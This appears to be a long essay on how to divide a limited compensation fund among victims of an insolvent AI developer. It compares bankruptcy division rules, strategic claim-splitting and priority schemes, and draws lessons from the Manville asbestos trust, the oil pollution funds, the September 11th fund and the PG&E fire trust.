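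*Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) explains the three puzzling answers with a rule from another passage of the Talmud. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person concedes half to the first, so they split only the contested half equally. The first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. All three answers follow if every pair of creditors divides its combined award in this way.

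When the money is less than half the total claims, the rule divides it equally, except that nobody receives more than half of their claim. When there is more money, the rule equalises losses instead, and nobody loses more than half of their claim. With $3 million, the result is the same as equal awards. With $5 million, the injured person receives $1 million, half her claim, and the other two receive $2 million each, whereas equal awards would give all three about $1.67 million.

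The table lists awards in millions of dollars, in the order person, firm, hospital.

| Rule | $3 million available | $5 million available | $8 million available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 0.83, 2.5, 1.67 | 1.33, 4, 2.67 |
| Equal awards | 1, 1, 1 | 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Equal losses | 0, 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 3.5, 1.5 | 0.67, 4.67, 2.67 |
| Talmud | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 4.5, 2.5 |

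### Dollars or people?

Aumann and Maschler explain that the proportional rule treats every dollar of debt alike, so that "one looks at dollars rather than people." They point out that other views are also reasonable. For example, if the money available is less than the smallest claim, each claimant could claim all of it, and it is hard to see why someone owed ten times as much should get a larger share.

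Equal awards favors the injured person only because her claim happens to be the smallest. Suppose 10,000 users of the AI system also claim $200 each for a week's lost service. Equal awards pays all of them in full, which takes $2 million and leaves the injured person about $333,000. The proportional rule would give her about $429,000 and each user about $43. AI accidents may well cause many trivial losses and a few severe ones, and equal awards would then wrongly favor the people with trivial losses.

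The equal-losses rule is harder still to defend for accident victims, since small claimants can end up with nothing. Maimonides, the medieval authority on Jewish law, preferred equal awards for bankruptcy. He used equal losses when all the bidders at an auction back out and must share the seller's loss.

The argument for the Talmud rule is that half a debt is a psychological dividing line. Creditors who recover more than half think about what is still missing, while those who recover less write the debt off and are glad of whatever they get. Aumann and Maschler add that it would be unjust for creditors to end up on different sides of that line. This is interesting as an account of an ancient text but gives a modern court little help, because the money after a mass accident will often be far below half the claims, and in that range the rule simply gives everyone equal awards up to a ceiling.

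Experiments suggest that people's sense of fairness depends on who the claimants are. In one that Thomson describes, Bosmans and Schokkaert asked people to divide the remains of a bankrupt firm among its investors, and to divide money among retired people when there was too little to pay their pensions in full. Answers were closer to proportional for the investors and closer to equal for the pensioners. Accident victims seem more like the pensioners, because they didn't choose to invest and may depend on the money, but that is a guess based on a similar case.

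### What happens when a claimant splits a claim

The equal awards rule also has a practical weakness, because the result depends on the number of claimants. If the hacked firm spreads its $6 million claim over three subsidiaries, which claim $2 million each, there are five claimants and each receives $0.6 million. The firm's total rises from $1 million to $1.8 million, while the person and the hospital each fall from $1 million to $0.6 million. If the firm could split its claim into 60 claims of $100,000, it would collect about $2.9 million of the $3 million.

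Under the proportional rule the firm receives 25% of each piece, so its total stays at $1.5 million however finely it divides the claim.

The equal-losses rule instead rewards claimants who merge their claims. Separately, the person receives nothing and the hospital receives $0.5 million. If they combined their claims into one of $6 million, it would equal the firm's claim, and they would receive $1.5 million between them.

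de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, proved that the proportional rule is the only one under which nobody can ever gain by splitting or merging claims. O'Neill had already proved a version that needed extra conditions. The running example shows why the result holds. Break all the claims into pieces of $2 million, which gives one piece to the person, three to the firm and two to the hospital. Six identical claims should receive identical payments, so each piece gets $0.5 million. If splitting makes no difference, the original claimants must receive what their pieces received, which is $0.5 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. Those are the proportional shares.

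This matters because creditors in American bankruptcies can often sell their claims, and investment funds buy them in bulk. An insurer that has compensated 500 victims may also take over their claims. Under the proportional rule, selling or merging claims doesn't change what the other claimants receive. Under equal awards, a court would have to decide each time whether the new holder has 500 claims or one.

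The court could count the people originally harmed and ignore later transfers, which would stop the most obvious abuse. But a hacked business may have 12 subsidiaries that each suffered a real loss, and it could then receive up to 12 times as much as a competitor that ran the same business through one company. Payments per head are much safer when only human beings qualify, because an injured person can't split into several claimants.

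### When proving a claim costs money

The mathematics so far assumes that everyone knows what each claim is worth. In reality claimants have to prove their losses, and *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies how the cost of proving a loss affects what people claim.

Suppose the hacked firm must spend 20 cents on lawyers and experts for every dollar it claims. If it claims its full $6 million, it receives $1.5 million, spends $1.2 million and keeps $0.3 million. If it claims only $3.5 million and the others don't change their claims, it receives about $1.1 million, spends $0.7 million and keeps about $0.4 million. An honest firm therefore keeps more money by leaving out part of its loss. But if claims cost almost nothing, everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

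Zumer and colleagues found that the proportional rule guarantees honest claims only if proving a true claim costs nothing and each false dollar claimed costs the claimant at least a dollar. The best rule on this test is a variant of the Talmud rule that switches from equal awards to equal losses earlier, at one third of the claims when there are three claimants. In the example, it would pay $0.67 million, $1.17 million and $1.17 million. It guarantees honest claims as long as proving a true claim costs no more than 33 cents per dollar and making a false one costs at least 67 cents per dollar.

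That advantage shrinks as the number of claimants grows, because the switch comes at one divided by that number. With 1,000 claimants, proving a claim could cost no more than a tenth of a cent per dollar, and each dollar falsely claimed would have to cost 99.9 cents. In a mass accident, this rule is hardly more forgiving than the proportional one. The more useful lesson for designers of distribution plans is to keep honest claims cheap to prove and to punish false ones.

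### Bodily injury first

Paying every claimant the same percentage gives a dollar lost by a company the same weight as a dollar that someone needs for surgery. One alternative is to pay all bodily injury claims in full before any others. In the example, the injured person receives $2 million, and the firm and the hospital share the remaining $1 million in proportion to their claims.

| Rule, with $3 million available | Injured person | Hacked firm | Hospital |
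|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Bodily injury first | $2 million | $0.6 million | $0.4 million |
| $0.5 million hardship payment, then equal percentages | $0.83 million | $1.30 million | $0.87 million |
| No claim counts for more than $3 million | $0.75 million | $1.125 million | $1.125 million |

The case for paying injured people before companies is that a company can insure its computers, spread a loss over many shareholders and, at worst, close. A person who can no longer work cannot replace her body and has usually lost her only income. Compensation also pays for things such as rehabilitation, which lose their value if they arrive late or only in part.

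The firm receives $0.9 million less, and the hospital $0.6 million less, than if every claimant were paid the same percentage of their claim. Some of that loss falls on individuals, such as the firm's staff or patients whose treatment the hospital postpones. A sole trader who loses her livelihood to a hacking attack may be worse off than somebody with a minor injury, yet she would be paid after him.

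If there are enough injuries, everyone else receives nothing. Ten people with claims of $2 million each would divide the $3 million, and each would get 15% of their claim. Business creditors who expect nothing have little reason to support a plan. A Chapter 11 plan can put injury victims in a separate class and pay them more, but if the class of business creditors votes against it, the judge must decide whether the difference in treatment is unfair.

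The priority also gives claimants a strong reason to call their losses bodily injuries. A broken leg is easy to classify, but a psychotic episode after months of conversation with a chatbot is much harder, as is the depression of someone whose therapy notes an AI agent published. A milder version would reserve part of the fund, perhaps half, for injuries and let the other claimants share the rest, so that classification would no longer determine whether a claimant gets everything or nothing.

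### Hardship payments and caps

A hardship payment gives people in urgent need a fixed sum before anyone has valued all the claims. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) analyses a similar mathematical rule. Every claimant receives a fixed minimum, or the whole claim if that is smaller, and the rest of the money is divided in proportion to what each claimant is still owed. With a minimum of zero, this is the proportional rule, and raising the minimum moves it towards equal awards.

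A minimum for every claimant would bring back the splitting problem. If the minimum were $0.5 million, the firm could raise its total from about $1.3 million to about $1.7 million by claiming through three subsidiaries. Limiting the minimum to human beings avoids this. The injured person then receives $0.5 million at once and $0.83 million in all, and the firm and the hospital receive about 13% less than they would without the minimum.

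That seems a modest sacrifice for letting her pay for care during what could be several years of argument. The main risk is that the court later decides the developer did not cause her injury, by which time she has probably spent the money and the other claimants will not get it back. These payments should therefore be small compared with what each claimant is likely to receive in the end, and should go only to those with some evidence that the AI system harmed them.

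Caps protect small claimants from very large ones. If no claim counts for more than $3 million, the three claims become $2 million, $3 million and $3 million, and each claimant receives 37.5% of the capped amount. Only the firm receives less than it would under equal percentages. But if the firm can split its claim into three claims of $2 million, it avoids the cap and receives about $1.64 million. That is more than equal percentages would have paid it, because the cap still reduces the hospital's claim.

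A cap on personal injury claims is harder to justify, because the largest claims are often for the most serious injuries. A child who needs care for 60 years might have a $20 million claim. Counting it as $3 million would severely cut her share to help people with smaller losses. A cap on business losses, applied to each corporate group as a whole, would protect individuals without cutting the shares of the most seriously injured.

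### Fixed payments for different AI harms

A schedule sets payments by type of injury instead of valuing each claim individually. Suppose a plan gives 100 points for a death, 40 for a serious permanent injury and 1 for exposed medical records. If there are 5 deaths, 20 serious injuries and 1,700 people with exposed records, the points total 3,000. With $3 million available, each point is worth $1,000, so a bereaved family receives $100,000 and a person whose records were exposed receives $1,000.

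Paying a fixed amount for each category of injury is quick and inexpensive. Claimants have to prove only which category they belong to, and two people with the same injury receive the same payment even if one has a better lawyer. The rule disadvantages people whose injury is much worse than usual for its category, such as a pianist who loses a finger and receives the same payment as anyone else who loses one.

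Damages for a death often depend on lost income, so a well-paid engineer's family may claim several times as much as a retired teacher's. Paying every family the same percentage of its claim preserves that gap. A schedule that sets a flat payment for each death removes the gap and spares both families an argument about future earnings, although the engineer's children may have lost more financial support. An extra sum for each dependent child would partly address that objection.

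A schedule works badly for hacking losses, because they range from an afternoon's inconvenience to the destruction of a business. Invoices can prove what a victim paid to restore its systems. Lost profits are much more speculative, so a plan could cap claims for them. A cap would hurt a young company that had few repair bills but missed the one contract it needed to survive.

A chatbot can defame somebody by falsely stating that they committed a crime. In some defamation cases, American courts let juries presume harm to reputation without proof of financial loss, so two victims of similar statements can win very different sums. A modest fixed payment plus any proven loss of income would be more consistent, but it would undercompensate a retired person whose neighbours now shun him, since he has no salary to lose.

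Claims over exposed personal data could take most of the money, especially where a statute fixes a sum for each victim. Illinois's biometric privacy law, for example, allows $1,000 for a negligent violation. If 100,000 people each claimed $1,000 from the small developer, alongside the three original claimants, claims would total $112 million and everyone would receive about 2.7% of what they claimed. The injured person's payment would fall from $500,000 to about $54,000, and each person whose data leaked would receive about $27.

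The points schedule doesn't solve this by itself. If 3,000 more people with exposed records came forward, the value of each point would halve, and so would each payment for a death. A plan can prevent that by setting aside a fixed part of the money for data claims, however many arrive. Payments to people in that group may then be too small to be worth mailing, but someone whose violent former partner found her through a leaked address could claim separately for the resulting harm.

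A schedule also creates conflicts among victims. The Clearview AI settlement, which paid victims with a stake in the company, gave ten shares to each claimant in Illinois, five to each in California, New York and Virginia, and one to everyone else, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition service web scraping preserved with court approval*. The weights reflected the relief available under each state's law, so someone in Ohio would receive a tenth as much as someone in Illinois for having a photograph in the same database.

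In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, undid the settlement because the nationwide class and the state groups lacked separate representatives, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (2026). Every extra share for Illinois reduced the value of the other shares, so a person negotiating for everybody had to favour someone. A plan for AI victims would need separate representatives at least for groups paid from the same pot on different terms. Separate representatives cost money, but much less than starting again after an appeal.

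### Punitive damages and fines

Punitive damages and fines are meant to punish and deter. When the developer is insolvent, the money for them usually comes out of other victims' compensation.

Suppose a jury awards the injured person $20 million in punitive damages on top of her $2 million loss. If the punitive award ranked equally with compensation, claims would total $32 million and each claimant would receive about 9.4% of what they were owed. She would get $2.06 million, slightly more than she lost. The firm would receive about $0.56 million instead of $1.5 million, and the hospital about $0.38 million instead of $1 million. The developer would pay $3 million with or without the punitive award.

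Chapter 7 avoids this result by paying punitive damages only after ordinary unsecured claims, even those filed late. Section 726 of the Bankruptcy Code (govinfo) gives fines and penalties the same low rank. Earlier law disallowed more of these claims altogether, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Collection, Liquidation, and Distribution of the Estate*.

A claimant cannot escape the low rank of punitive damages by winning early and placing a lien on the developer's building. Section 724 lets the trustee cancel a lien that secures punitive damages or a fine, according to the Senate report reproduced in the U.S. Code (1994). An earlier bankruptcy does not change the nature of the debt either. When the Matheson trucking companies went through Chapter 11 a second time, seven claimants argued that the first plan had turned their punitive award into an ordinary debt. The court's *Opinion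 Subordinating Punitive Damages* (2025) rejected that argument.

Paying punitive damages last does not weaken deterrence if the developer will lose everything it owns in any case. This can be true even of a developer that could pay all the compensation but not the punitive damages as well. Suppose the developer has $14 million and owes the three claimants $12 million in compensation, plus $10 million in punitive damages to the injured person. It loses the whole $14 million whichever is paid first. If the injured person collects everything she is owed first, only $2 million remains for the other two, who are owed $10 million. If compensation comes first, all three are compensated in full and she receives the remaining $2 million as punitive damages.

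Paying punitive damages only after everyone has been compensated still has drawbacks. Lawyers may be less willing to take difficult cases without the prospect of a large punitive award, and claimants may wait years for theirs because some victims have not yet discovered their injuries. Punitive damages therefore work best after a smaller accident, when the developer can still pay both compensation and punitive damages, and they can make it change its conduct before it causes a loss it cannot cover.

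Fines raise the same problem, except that the money goes to a government. A $12 million civil penalty that ranked equally with the victims' $12 million of claims would cut their payment from 25% to 12.5% of what they are owed. Some penalties deserve a higher rank than others because the regulator passes the money on to victims, and section 726 lowers the rank of a penalty only to the extent that it doesn't compensate for actual financial loss. Fixed sums under privacy statutes are difficult to rank because they partly compensate for losses that are hard to prove and partly punish. Lowering their rank would keep the 100,000 data claims above from reducing the injured person's payment, but it might leave people whose data leaked with nothing.

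### Insurers that want their money back

An insurer that has paid a victim can often take over the victim's claim against whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. If the hacked firm had full cyber insurance, its insurer could hold the $6 million claim. If that claim ranked equally with the other two, the insurer would receive $1.5 million. If it ranked last, the insurer would receive nothing, and the $3 million would cover half of the other two claims instead of a quarter.

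Supporters of ranking insurers lower argue that the insurer charged a premium to carry this risk and can spread the loss over many customers, which the person and the hospital cannot do. Insurers answer that the money they recover helps keep premiums down, and that the firm would have shared equally if it had never bought insurance, so other claimants gain from its decision to insure. The objection is fair, but many policyholders can bear a slightly higher premium more easily than one person can bear a large uncompensated loss.

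The injured person may gain little if only her own insurer is ranked behind the other claimants. Suppose a health insurer has paid $1.2 million of her $2 million loss. If all claimants receive the same percentage of their claims, the insurer receives $300,000 and she receives $200,000 for the remaining $800,000. If the insurer ranks last, her payment rises only to about $222,000, because most of the insurer's $300,000 goes to the firm and the hospital, whose claims are much larger.

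She would do better if the plan kept the $500,000 allotted for her injury and let her draw on it before her insurer does. She would then receive the whole $500,000, and the other claimants would receive the same amount as before. Many American states have a similar rule, the made-whole doctrine, which makes an insurer wait to be repaid until its customer has been fully compensated. Insurance contracts can often override it, so a distribution plan that relies on it may need the insurers' agreement.

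## What happened when earlier compensation funds ran short?

A compensation fund usually has to start paying before it knows how much money there is or who has a claim, whereas mathematical rules for dividing money assume that both are known. The Manville asbestos trust, the international oil pollution funds, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund and the PG&E Fire Victim Trust all faced this problem, and they differed greatly in how they treated late claimants.

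### Manville paid its first claimants in full

Johns-Manville was once the largest American producer of asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust can cause lung disease and cancer 10 to 45 years after people breathe it in. The company filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. Its reorganisation plan let it stay in business and moved its injury claims to a trust, which opened in November 1988.

According to the U.S. District Court's *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995), the trust received $869 million in cash, insurance money and other sums due. It also received 80% of the company's shares, bonds that would pay $75 million a year from 1991 to 2014, and a right to part of the company's later profits. David Austern, the trust's general counsel, said in *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern* (2002) that the whole package was worth $2.05 billion in 1988.

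Forecasters had told the bankruptcy court to expect between 83,000 and 100,000 claims by 2049, at an average of $25,000 each. On those figures the trust could pay everyone, so it began paying claims in full, roughly in the order they arrived. In 1989 it settled 14,000 claims at an average of more than $40,000. By the end of March 1990, 16 months after opening, it had received over 140,000 claims.

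The trust also had to defend itself against lawsuits. If it failed to process a claim within 120 days, the claimant could sue, and other asbestos companies could bring the trust into their own cases. By the spring of 1990 it was a party to more than 90,000 lawsuits and faced hundreds of trials a month. It spent over $40 million on outside lawyers in just part of that year. Claimants who sued could get ahead of those who waited, so claimants kept racing each other for payment, which the trust was supposed to prevent.

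The Manville asbestos trust ran out of cash in July 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manville Trust for Asbestos Victims to Get Cash Infusion* (1990). Judges stopped all payments that summer except to people who were gravely ill or in extreme financial hardship. By November the trust had paid $679 million to about 15,700 people, an average of roughly $43,000 each. A court-appointed investigator concluded that the trust was "deeply insolvent".

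### From 100% to 5%

Manville agreed in November 1990 to pay the trust up to $520 million more over seven years. A class action then sought to change how the trust divided its money. An appeals court rejected the first settlement in 1992 because groups with conflicting interests lacked separate representatives, and the courts did not approve a second until January 1995. Most claimants therefore received nothing for more than four years.

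| Claimants | Share of claim paid | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paid before the 1990 halt | 100% | The trust expected at most 100,000 claims |
| Settled or won judgment before 19 November 1990, but still unpaid | About 70% | A compromise, after they argued that their claims were already final |
| Paid under the 1995 settlement | 10% | Expected claims far exceeded the trust's assets |
| Paid from June 2001 | 5% | Claims arrived much faster than forecast |

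Experts valued the trust's assets at between $1.8 billion and $2.5 billion, against more than $6.7 billion of claims already filed and over $20 billion expected over the following decades. The trust calculated that it could eventually pay 13.6%, but it started at 10% in case the forecasts were wrong. It had to review the percentage at least every three years. People already paid would receive a top-up if the percentage rose and would keep their money if it fell.

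The trust received about 59,000 claims in 2000 and 91,000 in 2001, together more than the highest original forecast for its entire life. *In Re Joint East. & South. Dist. Asbestos Litig* (Weinstein and Lifland, 2002) explains that the trustees halved payments to 5% because the money would probably have run out at 10%. The claimants' lawyers contested the cut but accepted it as an interim measure. The rate was still 5% when Lederer (2005) told a Senate committee that the trust had received more than 690,000 claims.

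The 1995 settlement valued a typical claim for mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos, at $200,000. The victim received $20,000 at the 10% rate and $10,000 at the 5% rate. Someone with the same illness who had settled and collected in 1989 might have received the full value.

### What Manville shows about paying in order

By the end of November 2002 the trust had paid $2.88 billion on 504,832 claims. The first 15,700 claimants, about 3% of the total, had received almost a quarter of that money.

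The trust also estimated that if it had gone on paying in full, it would have run out of money in 2000 after paying 71,641 people, and another 432,280 would have received nothing. Under the 1995 settlement, it expected to pay something to all 503,921. The trust wanted the settlement approved, and the judges thought its assumptions about Manville's share price favoured the settlement. When the trust recalculated with the same $10 share price in both cases, full payment still left about 420,000 people with nothing.

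On the recalculated figures, claimants as a group would also receive over $1 billion more under the settlement. Some of the gain came from investment returns, which claimants earned only by waiting. The rest came partly from spending less on lawyers and administration. The trust expected running costs of $164 per claim instead of $2,321, and expected to spend $7 million on litigation and dispute resolution over six years instead of $212 million. Most claimants would accept a fixed value for their disease, and the settlement largely kept the trust out of court.

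The bad forecast caused most of the shortage, and a pro rata rule would not have prevented it. Paying early claimants in full put the whole cost of the mistake on people who claimed later, many of whom did so because their disease had not appeared sooner.

In 1993 the appeals court held that the queue was never meant to give anyone a right to full payment. English judges in the Lloyd's litigation reached the opposite result for insurance money. The American view allowed the courts to change the rule after the trust had started paying. Anyone drafting the terms of a fund for AI victims should state from the start that an early place in the queue gives no right to full payment.

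### Why the asbestos forecasts kept failing

Forecasters repeatedly underestimated how many people would claim. Austern listed their successive predictions for the years 2002 to 2049.

| Year of forecast | Claims expected from 2002 to 2049 |
|---|---|
| 1993 | 48,600 |
| 1995 | 266,000 |
| 1997 | 333,500 |
| 2000 | 441,000 |
| 2001 | 1,422,000 |

The forecasters had mainly estimated how many people would become ill. But the number of claims also depended on lawyers, who advertised widely, organised mass X-ray screenings and could file cheaply by computer. Many of the new claimants had scarring that doctors could see but that did not yet affect their daily lives. Weinstein and Lifland concluded that cancer claims were fairly predictable and that most of the forecasting error came from these milder cases.

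The payment schedule made the problem worse. It set the payment for the most serious non-cancer disease at a quarter of the payment for mesothelioma, whereas by 2001 the ratio in courts and other trusts ranged from a thirteenth to less than a thirtieth. Cancer victims' share of the trust's payments fell from about 44% in the late 1990s to 24% after 2000. In 2002 the trust revised its schedule and asked for better medical evidence. A schedule for AI harms could also reduce the share going to the most seriously injured if it paid generously for a common minor injury, such as distress after a disturbing conversation with a chatbot.

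Asbestos trusts now routinely adjust their payment percentages. Another trust, for victims of the manufacturer Celotex, raised its percentage from 6.5% to 7.7% in 2015, according to the Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2015). The percentage later reached 8%, and the trustee cut it to 7% in June 2023, according to the trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023).

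### How the oil pollution funds pay before they know the total

When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), an intergovernmental body, can then add money up to a second limit. This system is based on two 1992 treaties (IOPC Funds, *1992 Fund Claims Manual*, 2019). The Funds' money comes from companies that receive oil carried by sea, and they pay for a large spill only after it has happened. In November 2025, for example, the IOPC Funds decided to collect £15 million for a spill from the *Marine Honour* (IOPC Funds, 2025).

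All the victims of a spill share one limited sum. If their claims might exceed it, a committee of member states sets a provisional percentage, and the Funds pay each victim that percentage of their proven loss while other claims are still arriving.

The *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002 and polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal. Only €171.5 million was available to cover fishing losses, clean-up costs and the claims expected from the Spanish and French tourist industries, which were up to €50 million each. In May 2003 the committee limited payments to 15%. *Prestige payments limited*, published in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports that the French environment minister went on television to call the decision premature.

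The committee was right to be cautious. The Funds raised the level to 30% in 2006, with government guarantees to protect them against overpaying. But after the Spanish courts had fixed the losses, the final share for Spanish claimants was only 15.22%, as Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2022) reports. The Funds paid out the last €27.2 million for them in November 2019, 17 years after the ship sank, and kept back €804,800 for possible claims from France and Portugal.

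After the tanker *Hebei Spirit* spilled oil off South Korea in December 2007, the committee set the payment level at 60%. It cut the level to 35% six months after the spill, when estimates of the damage had grown. Claimants eventually filed more than 127,000 claims. The committee raised the level years later, after the Korean courts had dealt with most of them.

The Funds were too cautious after the *Erika* broke up off France in 1999. They raised payments from 60% to 80% once tax records had clarified the losses of many small tourist businesses, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments*. They eventually paid 100%, so the only harm to victims was the delay, though that might have been very expensive for a hotel owner with a bank loan.

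Governments can help a fund pay more early on. The IOPC Funds' *Guidance for Member States* (2014) suggests that a state collect its own clean-up costs only after private victims have been paid, as the South Korean government did. The guidance also covers repayment of interim payments that turn out to be too high. An AI developer's richest creditors could also promise to wait until victims have been paid, but a cloud supplier has much less reason than a government to do so.

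### How a reserve protects someone who claims late

In the example of the small AI developer with $3 million and three claims worth $12 million, suppose an administrator thinks later claims could raise the total to $20 million. The administrator pays 15% of each claim now, a total of $1.8 million, and keeps $1.2 million in reserve for later claims.

The fourth victim then claims $3 million, and nobody else comes forward. Claims now total $15 million, so everyone should receive 20% of their claim. The administrator pays the fourth victim $600,000 and gives each of the other three another 5%, which uses up the remaining $600,000.

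A reserve can still be too small. If claims eventually reached $30 million, everyone's fair share would be 10%. The first three claimants would already have received 15% of their claims, and the later ones would share $1.2 million between claims of $18 million, or less than 7%. Roughly the same thing happened to Manville claimants after 2001.

Paying too little at first is easier to correct than paying too much, because the fund can send a second cheque but can rarely recover money that people have spent. But if no fourth victim ever came forward, the first three would have waited for $1.2 million that the fund could have paid them immediately. The fund therefore needs a date or a test for releasing its reserve. The *Erika* case suggests basing that decision on independent records as well as the number of people who have filed.

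### Who would have lost from the September 11th cuts

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund pays people injured or made ill by the 2001 attacks, and the families of those who died. Many recipients are firefighters, police officers and clean-up workers who breathed toxic dust. The money came from Congress rather than from an insolvent company, but this fund too had a fixed limit, of $7.375 billion.

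By 15 February 2019, the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (2019) had awarded nearly $5 billion on over 21,000 claims, an average of around $238,000. It had about $2 billion left for more than 19,000 pending claims and amendments, plus any new claims filed over almost two more years. Dividing the $2 billion equally among the pending cases alone would have given each about $105,000. The comparison is rough because some of those cases were only requests to change earlier awards.

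Rupa Bhattacharyya, the official in charge, decided to cut every award issued from 25 February, by 50% for claims the fund had received by 1 February and by 70% for later ones. For example, if three workers had the same illness, which the fund would previously have valued at $300,000, one who already had a decision would keep the full $300,000, one whose claim was still waiting would receive $150,000, and one who filed in March would receive $90,000.

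Later claimants were often not at fault, because some had not become ill until years after the attacks and others had filed on time but were waiting for the fund to reach their case. Bhattacharyya had hoped to spare everyone who filed before the announcement, but the fund could not afford to. According to the Associated Press' *9/11 fund running out of money for those with illnesses* (2019), she said she was "painfully aware of the inequity of the situation" but preferred it to leaving some valid claims unpaid. In its guidance to claimants, the fund said it also tried to protect people with the most debilitating conditions.

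Paying only part of each award at first would have spread the loss more evenly. If the fund had initially paid 80%, it would have had about $1 billion more in February 2019. Sick people would have waited longer for part of their money, but fewer would have faced a cut of 50% or 70%.

The cuts lasted only a few months. ABC7 New York's *9/11 Victim Compensation Fund to cut payments to sick first responders, families* reported that members of Congress from both parties had introduced a bill to restore the money and make the fund permanent. The bill became law in July 2019, and the fund then paid people the amounts it had withheld. Congress also debated a national fund for asbestos victims for years, but never created one. People harmed by an AI developer might get help if they were as visible and widely admired as the September 11th responders, but designing a fund on that assumption would be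 unwise.

### How PG&E's share price changed what fire victims received

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, went bankrupt in 2019 after a series of wildfires. Under its reorganisation plan, a trust for the victims of fires in 2015, 2017 and 2018 got about half its funding in cash and half in PG&E shares. The trust received nearly 478 million shares in the summer of 2020.

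The trust decided what each claim was worth and then paid every victim the same percentage of their award. About 71,400 people had filed by the deadline in February 2021, but by that spring fewer than 200 had received a percentage payment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Payments To PG&E Wildfire Victims Up To $141M, But Process Moving Slow*. Several thousand vulnerable victims had received preliminary payments of up to $25,000, similar to the hardship payments an AI fund might offer.

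| Date | Total share of award paid | What allowed the increase |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 30% | First payment |
| February 2022 | 45% | A final $592 million from PG&E and about $500 million from selling 40 million shares |
| January 2023 | 60% | $2.82 billion from selling 190 million shares |
| April 2024 | 66% | The last share sales, and 97% of claims final |
| October 2024 | 70% | Nearly all victims had accepted their awards |
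| October 2026 | 71.25% | A settlement with Davey Tree, a company the trust had sued |

By 31 October 2026, the Fire Victim Trust (2026) had awarded $19.57 billion to 66,530 eligible claimants and paid $13.96 billion. A claimant awarded $200,000 received $60,000 in the first payment and, more than five years later, had received a total of $142,500.

The share price strongly affected how much victims received. PG&E traded at about $8 in the summer of 2021. The trust sold its first shares in January 2022 for around $12 each, and the 190 million it sold between October 2022 and January 2023 brought in nearly $15 each on average, based on the figures in Yanni (2023), *Trustee Announcement of Pro Rata Increase*. With almost 478 million shares and $19.57 billion of awards, each extra dollar on the average sale price raised the share of each award the trust could pay by about 2.4 percentage points.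 If the trust had sold everything at $8 instead of $15, that share would have been about 17 percentage points lower.

The trust gained by waiting, but the shares could have fallen instead. Manville's victims faced similar uncertainty because their trust owned most of the company. That trust expected to pay 13.6% in the end if it could sell its Manville shares for $12.71 each, but only 12% if they sold for $10.

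### Should AI victims accept shares?

PG&E is an encouraging example of paying victims in shares, but shares in an AI developer would usually be riskier. PG&E is a regulated utility, and most of its customers can't easily switch to another company for electricity delivery, whereas an AI developer's customers and engineers can leave. PG&E's shares also traded on a stock exchange, so the trust could sell them in large blocks. Victims who own part of a private company, as in the Clearview AI settlement, may have to wait years for a buyer.

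The shares would also tend to lose value when the fund needed more money. If investigators found that a faulty model had harmed twice as many people as expected, claims would rise and investors would probably sell. Suppose the small developer gives its three victims $1.5 million in cash and 150,000 shares at $10 each, again worth $3 million in total. At that price, the victims would receive 25% of their claims. If the shares fell to $2, they would receive 15%, or only 7.5% if new claims also doubled the total. If the shares rose to $20 with no new claims, they would receive 37.5%.

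Shares still make sense when the alternative is a liquidation that pays very little. As a precaution, the trust could base its first payment only on cash and sell the shares gradually under a published plan. Selling early would give up possible gains, but people who need money for medical care cannot easily bear the risk of holding a technology company's shares. If investors want the victims to accept shares, they could promise to buy the shares back at a minimum price. The promise would be valuable only if it came from someone who could still pay after the developer had failed.

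PG&E also gave the victims' trust its own claims against contractors and advisers, and the trust collected settlements from several of them, including the consulting firm McKinsey. An AI developer could likewise transfer its claims against, for example, a security contractor that missed a known fault. Such money may arrive late, so it should not count towards the first payment.

### Running a fund without spending it

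Administrative costs matter more when a fund pays only a small percentage of each claim. If a fund pays 10% of a $25,000 claim, the claimant receives $2,500, which is barely more than a processing cost of $2,321. A processing cost of $164 is easier to justify. The 1995 Manville settlement also limited lawyers' fees to 25% of what their clients recovered.

Funds can go too far in cutting the cost of processing claims. By 2001, more than 30% of Manville's new claims came from people who had worked in textile mills and other factories that did not make asbestos products, and the trust struggled to check whether they had breathed Manville's asbestos. Purdue's opioid fund had the opposite problem because it demanded records that many victims could no longer obtain. An AI fund would probably do best with simple standard forms, random audits, and more careful checks on the largest claims.

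### Why AI claims may be harder to predict and prove

In the four older schemes, some evidence connected each victim to the cause of their harm. Investigators can compare a burned house's location with where and when a wildfire spread. Mesothelioma rarely has a cause other than asbestos. A September 11th claimant can show that they worked near the World Trade Center and have a recognised illness.

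Some AI harms would be just as easy to trace. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's files, the hospital may have computer logs that show what happened. It is much harder to prove that a chatbot caused someone's suicide or mental breakdown, because other causes are nearly always possible and researchers have no long record of similar cases. A patient who followed an AI system's bad medical advice might have become just as ill without it. A fund could pay less for claims with weaker evidence, instead of paying them in full or rejecting them, but it would then need to prevent large numbers of weak claims from using up the money, as they did at Manville.

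The number of victims is also uncertain, though not always for the same reason as with asbestos. Account records would give a fund a better starting list than Manville had, but they would not show how many people the developer's customers had harmed by using a faulty model's answers. If the developer had published the model's weights, people could keep running an unknown number of copies after it closed. Computer filing helped asbestos lawyers bring claims in bulk, and AI tools will probably make bulk filing even cheaper.

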